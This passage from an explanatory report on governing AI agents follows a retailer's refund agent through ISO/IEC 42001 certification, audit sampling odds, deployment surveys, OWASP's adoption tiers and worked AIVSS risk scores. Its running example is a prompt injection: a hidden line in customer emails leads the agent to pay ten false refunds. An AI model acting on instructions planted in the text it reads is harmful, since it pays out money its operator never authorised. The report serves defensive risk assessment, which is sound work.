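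A list of permitted destinations at OpenAI might not have prevented that breach, because the agent was looking for public statistics and the portal published them. Authorisation checks on the non-public files probably would have prevented it, and the agency could have added them without knowing about AI agents. The useful control for the delay in notification was a deadline in OpenAI's own incident plan. A retailer that builds on a supplier's model should put such a deadline in the contract, because the supplier may learn of an incident weeks before the retailer does.

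### What a certificate covers

The retailer can't inspect a supplier's token storage, so it may ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead. The general rules for certifiers are in ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifying AI management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces many clauses from both.

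Under these rules, a certificate must list the activities, products and services in its scope and identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also include a notice that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. The holder may not put the certifier's mark on a product or suggest that the certificate covers activities outside its scope.

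A retailer choosing a refund agent could use this information as follows:

- Confirm the certificate with the certifier, which must give its status and scope on request, except in unusual cases such as a security concern.
- Check that the scope includes the refund agent. "Development of speech recognition software in Dublin" would not.
- Check the supplier's role. The audit has to identify whether the client produces, provides or uses AI, and a certificate for a company's internal use of AI has little bearing on an agent it sells.
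- Ask the supplier for the statement of applicability in the version that the certificate names. The certifier can't release it without the supplier's written consent.
- Look in that statement for controls on event logs, suppliers and limits, and read the reasons for any that the supplier left out.

Advertising rarely specifies which systems a certification covers. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a page from the contact-centre software vendor Genesys, describes certification as demonstrating that a company applies the standard's principles and controls "to ensure responsible development and use of AI systems". A buyer would need the certificate itself to determine its scope.

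The certificate covers the supplier's management system. In the second stage of the audit, the certifier checks that the supplier has implemented the system and follows its own policies. Those policies may allow a certain rate of wrong refunds, so even a certificate with the right scope does not show that the refund agent is safe.

Auditors also work from samples, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to tell the client that this introduces uncertainty. Suppose a supplier runs 40 agents for different shops, four of which lack a working refund limit, and an auditor picks five at random. The chance that none of the four is in the sample is:

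C(36, 5) ÷ C(40, 5) = 376,992 ÷ 658,008 ≈ 57%

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The auditor would more likely than not miss the problem. A real auditor would probably choose the riskiest agents instead of drawing lots, which improves the odds but does not make the audit a test of every agent.

The supplier's certificate is also limited because the supplier may change its model every few weeks, while surveillance audits are yearly. The supplier has to tell the certifier about major changes to its management system, but it can replace a model without changing that management system. The certificate also doesn't cover the retailer's choices. A carefully managed agent can still do a lot of damage if the retailer connects it to an account with access to every order.

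Product certification is separate and falls under ISO/IEC 17065. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), a product scheme can use a management-system certificate to avoid testing the same thing twice. The certificate could therefore be part of the evidence for certifying an agent, but someone would still have to assess the agent itself.

It is also unclear how many suppliers hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Published counts range from about 100 to just under 400. A chart of ISO's annual survey results in Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) covers 16 standards but omits ISO/IEC 42001. *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, by the accounting firm BDO, says formal certification is less common among companies that use AI only internally, so a retailer with a custom agent is less likely than a supplier to be certified.

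### Why a certificate is still better than a questionnaire

Suppliers and certifiers can reasonably reply to these objections that certification adds an independent check, whereas suppliers answer questionnaires about themselves and often nobody checks the answers. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* promises "independent verification" that an organisation has established effective processes. The company sells certification, but the rules that NABCB reproduces give its claim some support.

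An auditor has to gather evidence through interviews, observation and records. If a supplier writes that it reviews its agents' permissions every quarter, the auditor can ask for the last four reviews and speak to the people who carried them out. The certifier can issue a certificate only after it has verified that the supplier has corrected any major failures and accepted the supplier's plan for correcting any minor ones. If the supplier withholds confidential records, the certifier must refuse to go ahead unless it can audit the system adequately without them.

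The rules also require auditors to be independent and competent. A certifier may not advise its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and the person who decides on the certificate can't be one of the auditors. Each auditor needs at least four years of work in information technology or data protection and at least one year related to AI systems.

One year of experience is not much for judging whether an agent can resist prompt injection. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes AI management system certification as a new market. To allow for a shortage of experienced people, during a transition period that ends in 2027 a team leader can qualify with three audits of information security systems instead of three of AI management systems. Certificates issued before July 2025 predate ISO/IEC 42006, so a buyer could ask which rules the certifier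 applied.

A certificate also lets the retailer complain to the certifier if the supplier ignores a report that its agent is paying false claims. The certifier then has to consider whether the supplier's management system is working. It may audit the supplier at short notice and can suspend the certificate for serious or persistent failures. A questionnaire gives the retailer no similar recourse unless the contract makes the answers binding.

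The certificate is fairly good evidence that the supplier has people and procedures for dealing with a fault, but weak evidence about any particular fault. For the ten refunds, the retailer can get better evidence by asking for a trial account and running the kind of replay test it would use to investigate an incident, with the hidden line worded several ways. It should then repeat the test whenever the supplier announces a new model, and occasionally between announcements.

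## How organisations rank agent risks

A company with several agents can't fix every weakness at once, so it needs a way to decide which agent to deal with first. The published methods differ in how much weight they give to who built the agent.

### How common each deployment is

Hybrid deployments are probably the most common, although the surveys measure different things. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* finds that 47% of organisations combine off-the-shelf agents with components they built, 21% use only pre-built agents and 20% build their own. The remaining 12% may have had no agents, or may not have known. Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, and the research firm Material surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in the United States in late 2025.

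KPMG's *Agentic AI untangled* (2026) gives a higher figure for the mixed approach. In the firm's poll for the third quarter of 2025, 57% of organisations favoured a blend of building and buying, up from 51% the previous quarter. Only 42% had integrated agents into their workflows, so if both figures cover the same respondents, at least 15% favoured a blend before integrating any agents. KPMG sells advice on building, buying and co-developing agents.

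PYMNTS, which publishes news and research on payments, has reported that 71% of respondents build agents and 43% buy them. These add up to 114%, so some respondents must have given both answers. Counted the same way, 67% of respondents to Anthropic's survey build at least part of their agents (47% + 20%) and 68% buy at least part (47% + 21%). The two surveys' results are similar for building but differ for buying.

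Some of the remaining difference comes from definitions. Anthropic counts an agent as the organisation's own if the organisation built it with a provider's API. The refund agent that runs on a supplier's model over the internet would therefore count as the organisation's own, but this report classes it as a hybrid. By this report's definition, the hybrid share is probably well above 47%.

All these percentages are shares of organisations, not agents. A bank with thirty bought note-taking assistants and one custom agent that moves money counts as one "hybrid" respondent, and its answer doesn't show which agent matters more.

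### The organisation's own criteria

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the ranking of risks to each organisation, which sets its own risk criteria under Clause 6.1. Different criteria can put the same risks in the opposite order.

Suppose the refund agent handles 300 claims a day, almost all of them valid. A hidden instruction gets through once every ten days and costs the retailer $400, or $40 a day on average. The agent also wrongly refuses 3% of claims, which costs customers:

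300 × 0.03 × $40 = $360 a day

A retailer that looked only at its own losses would deal with the fraud first. If it gave customers' losses equal weight, it would start with the refusals. The standard does not specify how much weight customers' losses should get.

In SP 800-228, Chandramouli and Butcher rank controls instead of agents. Basic controls come first, and advanced ones are for the riskiest APIs. This order is based on the API that receives the call, so it works for any agent, whoever built it, but doesn't help the retailer choose between two agents that call the same API.

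### OWASP's adoption tiers

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, a guide for developers, security staff and decision-makers published in June 2026, sets out a method that starts from the type of agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), the guide contains an Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, which compares what an organisation has deployed with how well it governs those deployments. The magazine lists six deployment tiers. The examples in the last column apply them to the retailer.

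| Tier | Type of deployment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AT0 | Shadow AI, which employees use without approval | A worker pastes complaints into a personal chatbot account |
| AT1 | An assistant inside a vendor's product, under the vendor's full control | A "summarise" button in the help-desk software |
| AT2 | An AI platform that uses the company's data but can't run arbitrary code | The third-party refund agent |
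| AT3 | An agent that an employee sets up without programming and that acts on real data | A returns manager's parcel-tracking agent |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code | A developer's coding agent |
| AT5 | An agent built in-house, whose identity, tools and boundaries the company controls | The custom refund agent |

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the scale extends to multi-agent and federated systems, so the full model probably has tiers above these. The hybrid refund agent is closest to AT5, but the retailer doesn't control the boundaries of the connectors that other companies run.

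The second scale covers governance. At Level 0, the organisation doesn't recognise that agents carry distinct risks. At Level 1, it runs pilots without defined limits on autonomy. Level 2 adds formal policies, a named owner and human involvement in high-impact decisions, but monitoring is only periodic. At Level 3, the organisation monitors agents in real time, can pause them and uses software to enforce its policies.

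To use the model, the retailer would:

1. Put each agent in a tier.
2. Rate its governance of that agent.
3. Find the cell where the two meet. Green means that governance matches the deployment, yellow that the security team may not see everything, and red that governance is inadequate.
4. For a mismatch, either invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are enough.

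The retailer has a named owner and a monthly log review, which puts it at about Level 2. That probably isn't enough for a custom agent that pays refunds all night. Ariel Fogel, who co-led the report and works for the AI security company Pillar Security, introduced the model at an OWASP summit. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Fogel argued there that monitoring has to run at the same speed as the agents. The retailer could build live monitoring, or have an employee approve each refund until the monitoring exists.

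The last step is the most useful part of the model because it gives a small company something to do when it can't afford better controls. The tiers are a poor measure of danger. An employee who secretly gives a chatbot the password to the payments system has created an AT0 deployment, the lowest tier, while a custom agent that only reads the shop's opening hours is at AT5.

In a personal blog post, *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, Saleme calls the maturity model the clearest two-axis picture the field has published, but objects that it leaves out who validated the claimed level. The retailer could rate itself at Level 3 because it bought a dashboard, even if nobody watches it.

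### How AIVSS works

OWASP's other method, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), scores individual weaknesses. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). AIVSS extends the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. OWASP reasons that an agent's ability to plan, use tools and remember makes an existing flaw more damaging.

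The calculation has five steps:

1. Score the flaw with CVSS version 4.0. This is the base, *B*.
2. Rate the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, such as autonomy and access to tools, and add up the ratings to get *F*.
3. Choose a threat multiplier, *T*. It is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated a working attack, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical.
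4. Work out the uplift, which is the share of the gap between *B* and 10 that the agent's abilities fill.
5. Choose a mitigation factor, *M*. It is 1.00 for absent or weak mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones that the organisation has validated and can enforce consistently.

uplift = (10 − *B*) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (*B* + uplift) × *M*

The result, rounded to one decimal place, falls into a band: Low (up to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) or Critical (9.0 and above). OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equal and never to average scores, because the distance between two scores has no fixed meaning.

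### Scoring the three refund agents

The flaw to score is that text in a customer's email can make the agent pay out money, which is how the ten refunds happened. All three versions of the agent do the same job and have the same $100 limit per refund.

The base score is 5.3, which OWASP gives to a flaw that someone with an ordinary user account can easily exploit over the internet, with limited damage to the integrity of the system's data. OWASP's example concerns missing logs, but the same CVSS profile fits an attacker who needs a customer account with past orders and can steal about $400. An assessor who considered the loss serious would start with a higher score.

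| Input | Custom | Third-party | Hybrid | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Pays real refunds without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Can read and write, but only through a short list of permitted calls |
| Language | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Text in emails leads directly to tool calls |
| Context | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uses only the email and the order |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Output varies, within limits that software enforces |
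| Opacity | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | The supplier holds the third-party agent's prompts and tool calls; the other two have partial logs |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Remembers one claim at a time |
| Identity | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | The hybrid agent uses a different token for each connector |
| Multi-agent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Works alone |
| Self-modification | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Can't change its own settings |
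| Factor sum, *F* | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | |

The threat multiplier is 0.97, the default. The mitigation factor is 1.00, because the $100 limit does nothing to stop refunds of $40. For the custom agent:

uplift = (10 − 5.3) × 0.45 × 0.97 ≈ 2.05

AIVSS = (5.3 + 2.05) × 1.00 ≈ 7.4

The other two agents score 7.6. All three are rated High, so they tie under OWASP's rule, and the retailer could not use this flaw alone to choose between them.

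### Requiring approval for refunds

Now suppose an employee has to approve every refund. Autonomy drops from 1.0 to 0, which reduces the factor sum by one.

| Agent | Score without approval | Score with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | 7.4 (High) | 6.9 (Medium) |
| Third-party | 7.6 (High) | 7.1 (High) |
| Hybrid | 7.6 (High) | 7.1 (High) |

If only the custom agent needs approval, it drops a band and breaks the tie, but if only the third-party agent needs it, all three stay High. The difference between 6.9 and 7.1 comes from a single half-point, for opacity in one case and identity in the other. Two careful assessors could easily disagree about either half-point, so a retailer shouldn't move an agent down its list because of that difference.

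Removing the agent's ability to make payments on its own lowers the score by only about half a point, which is also odd. All ten factors have the same weight, so for this flaw autonomy counts no more than memory or self-modification.

The mitigation factor has a much larger effect. Suppose the retailer drops the blanket approval and has its software hold any second refund to the same customer within a month until a person approves it. The agent still pays most refunds alone, so its autonomy rating stays at 1.0. But this rule would hold at least nine of the ten refunds. If the retailer tests it against realistic attacks and shows that nobody can bypass it, the mitigation factor falls to 0.67:

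(5.3 + 2.05) × 0.67 ≈ 4.9

The narrower approval rule scores two points better than requiring approval for everything. That seems right, because people who approve 300 refunds a day quickly stop reading them. However, an assessor could also count requiring approval for everything as a partial mitigation, which would lower its score to 5.7. Anyone comparing two companies' AIVSS scores would need to know how each company treated its approval step.

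### Source, permissions and data

None of the ten factors covers who built the agent. In the example, the source of the agent affected the score only through opacity and identity, and by only 0.2 points. Changing what the custom agent can do makes a much larger difference:

| Version of the custom agent | Base | Factor sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads orders and drafts refunds for an employee to pay | 5.3 | 3.0 | 6.7 (Medium) |
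| Pays refunds of up to $100 through a short list of calls | 5.3 | 4.5 | 7.4 (High) |
| Has broad access to company systems, long-term memory and the ability to act as any employee | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 (High) |
| The same, with an administrator's account | 8.7 | 6.5 | 9.5 (Critical) |

The 8.7 in the last row is OWASP's base for an agent with leftover administrator credentials. Permissions and data count twice in AIVSS, because they raise both the base and the factors. The first row favours the scheme, since an agent that can't pay anyone should arguably have a lower base too.

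This only shows how the formula behaves. AIVSS has no input for an agent's source, so it can't show whether the source matters in practice.

To claim the 0.67 factor, the retailer has to validate a control and show that it works under real conditions. It can do that for a refund rule in its own software. If a supplier only promises that such a rule exists, the cautious choice is to leave the third-party agent at 7.6, or at 6.3 if the retailer gives partial credit. The custom agent with the tested rule scores 4.9, so where the control comes from matters far more here than in the first comparison.

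The retailer can close most of this gap without replacing the supplier. If the third-party agent has to request refunds through a small API that the retailer runs, the retailer provides the control and can test the rule itself, which brings the score down to 5.1.

An agent's source also adds flaws that the hidden email doesn't involve. With a third-party agent, thieves may steal the supplier's tokens, as they did with Drift. The harm again depends on what the tokens give access to. An administrator's account would give the thief almost everything, but the retailer's refund API allows only one operation and would still check each request. Building a custom agent doesn't remove supply-chain risk. OWASP's example of that risk, a compromised open-source library, scores 9.7, and a custom agent is at least as likely as a third-party one to depend on such a library.

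KPMG instead uses risk to choose an agent's source. It suggests building an agent when the data is highly sensitive, buying one when sensitivity is minimal, and co-developing one with a partner when sensitivity is moderate and the partner manages the risk. Its list of "must-haves" is the same for all three and includes least privilege, audit trails for each action, a way to undo errors, and escalation to a person. This fits the view that permissions and controls come first. The suggestion that a company can pass risk to a partner is less convincing, because customers will still hold the retailer responsible for a wrong refund.

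A company can reasonably rank its agents first by permissions, autonomy and data, and then use where each agent came from to decide how much to trust its controls. The adoption tiers nearly reverse this order, because they put a custom agent at AT5 and a third-party agent at AT2 even if both can make the same payments. The tiers are better for deciding how much governance the company must provide itself, since a company that builds an agent has nobody else to monitor it.

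### Problems with the scores

AIVSS separates agents poorly at its default settings. In OWASP's first eight worked examples, the CVSS base scores range from 5.8 to 9.4, but the final scores range only from 8.9 to 10.0. Seven of the eight are rated Critical, so a security team that followed the examples would have many top priorities.

Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, the lowest mitigation factor, so even the worst possible flaw scores 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, which is Medium. This factor alone can therefore keep a flaw from being rated above Medium, however severe the flaw is. OWASP calls 0.67 a provisional figure, set by consensus among the designers, and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their mitigations work.

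Earlier versions of the formula averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum instead of adding an uplift. Under that method, the custom refund agent would score (5.3 + 4.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 ≈ 4.8, which is Medium, compared with 7.4 under version 0.8. Because the score for the same flaw in the same agent depends on the version, a company should record the version next to the score.

Expert rankings also disagree. OWASP lists its ten core risks for AIVSS from most to least severe, based on expert assessment, and puts the manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions last. Its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists goal hijack first. The hidden line in the customer's email is an example of both risks.

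OWASP is working on a companion method that uses decision trees to turn a score into a decision about what to fix. This might suit a small retailer better than a decimal score alone.

### What companies say about governance

In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 leaders, 21% said they had mature governance of agents. At the OWASP launch, Fogel said that "most organizations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them", though Infosecurity Magazine reports no figure to support this. Both statements are limited evidence, because survey respondents may have understood "mature" differently and Fogel's employer benefits if companies worry about agent security.

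Organisations' plans suggest that the gap could widen. In Anthropic's survey, 57% of organisations already used agents for work with several stages, 16% used them for processes that cross teams or business functions, and 81% planned more complex uses for 2026. The main obstacles they named were integration with existing systems (46%), cost (43%) and data access and quality (42%). Governance isn't among the main barriers that Anthropic highlights, which suggests that it was not what most often held respondents back, though they didn't necessarily ignore it.

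Surveys are also better evidence of what leaders believe than of which controls exist, because they don't distinguish a written policy from a working control. The retailer's head of customer service could honestly report a $100 refund limit that no software enforces, and an interviewer would have to send a test refund of $150 to find out.

Self-reports are particularly weak for agents because leaders can't report agents they don't know about. A leader whose company has many AT0 deployments may report only two agents and say both are well governed. A leader who had discovered twenty more the week before would probably rate the company's governance lower, even though the company is now better able to deal with them.

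Vendor surveys have further problems. Anthropic questioned technical leaders, who probably chose the technology and may be more enthusiastic about agents than the staff who handle the complaints. Their answers are the basis for its finding that 80% of organisations already see measurable economic returns. The report's figures are also slightly inconsistent: the foreword puts the share of organisations that use AI to help with coding at nearly 90%, and a later page puts it at more than 90%. The deployment shares still have some use, but a difference of a few percentage points between two such surveys means very little.

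### Whether ranking reduces incidents

No published study appears to show that companies that use AIVSS or the adoption tiers, or hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, have fewer incidents with agents. Both OWASP methods date from 2026 in their current form, so a study this soon would be surprising.

Such a study would be hard to do well. Companies that seek certification may already be more careful than others, so they might have fewer incidents even without the certificate. Better monitoring, by contrast, raises the number of recorded incidents. If the retailer starts to check every second refund, it will find wrong payments it used to miss, so its incident count will go up in the year its controls improve.

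Comparing custom and third-party agents would have a similar problem. If companies follow KPMG's advice, they build agents for their most sensitive data and buy them for the rest. Custom agents could have more serious incidents even if they were better protected, because they handle more sensitive data. A fair comparison would need agents with similar permissions and data, and investigators who looked equally hard for failures in both groups.
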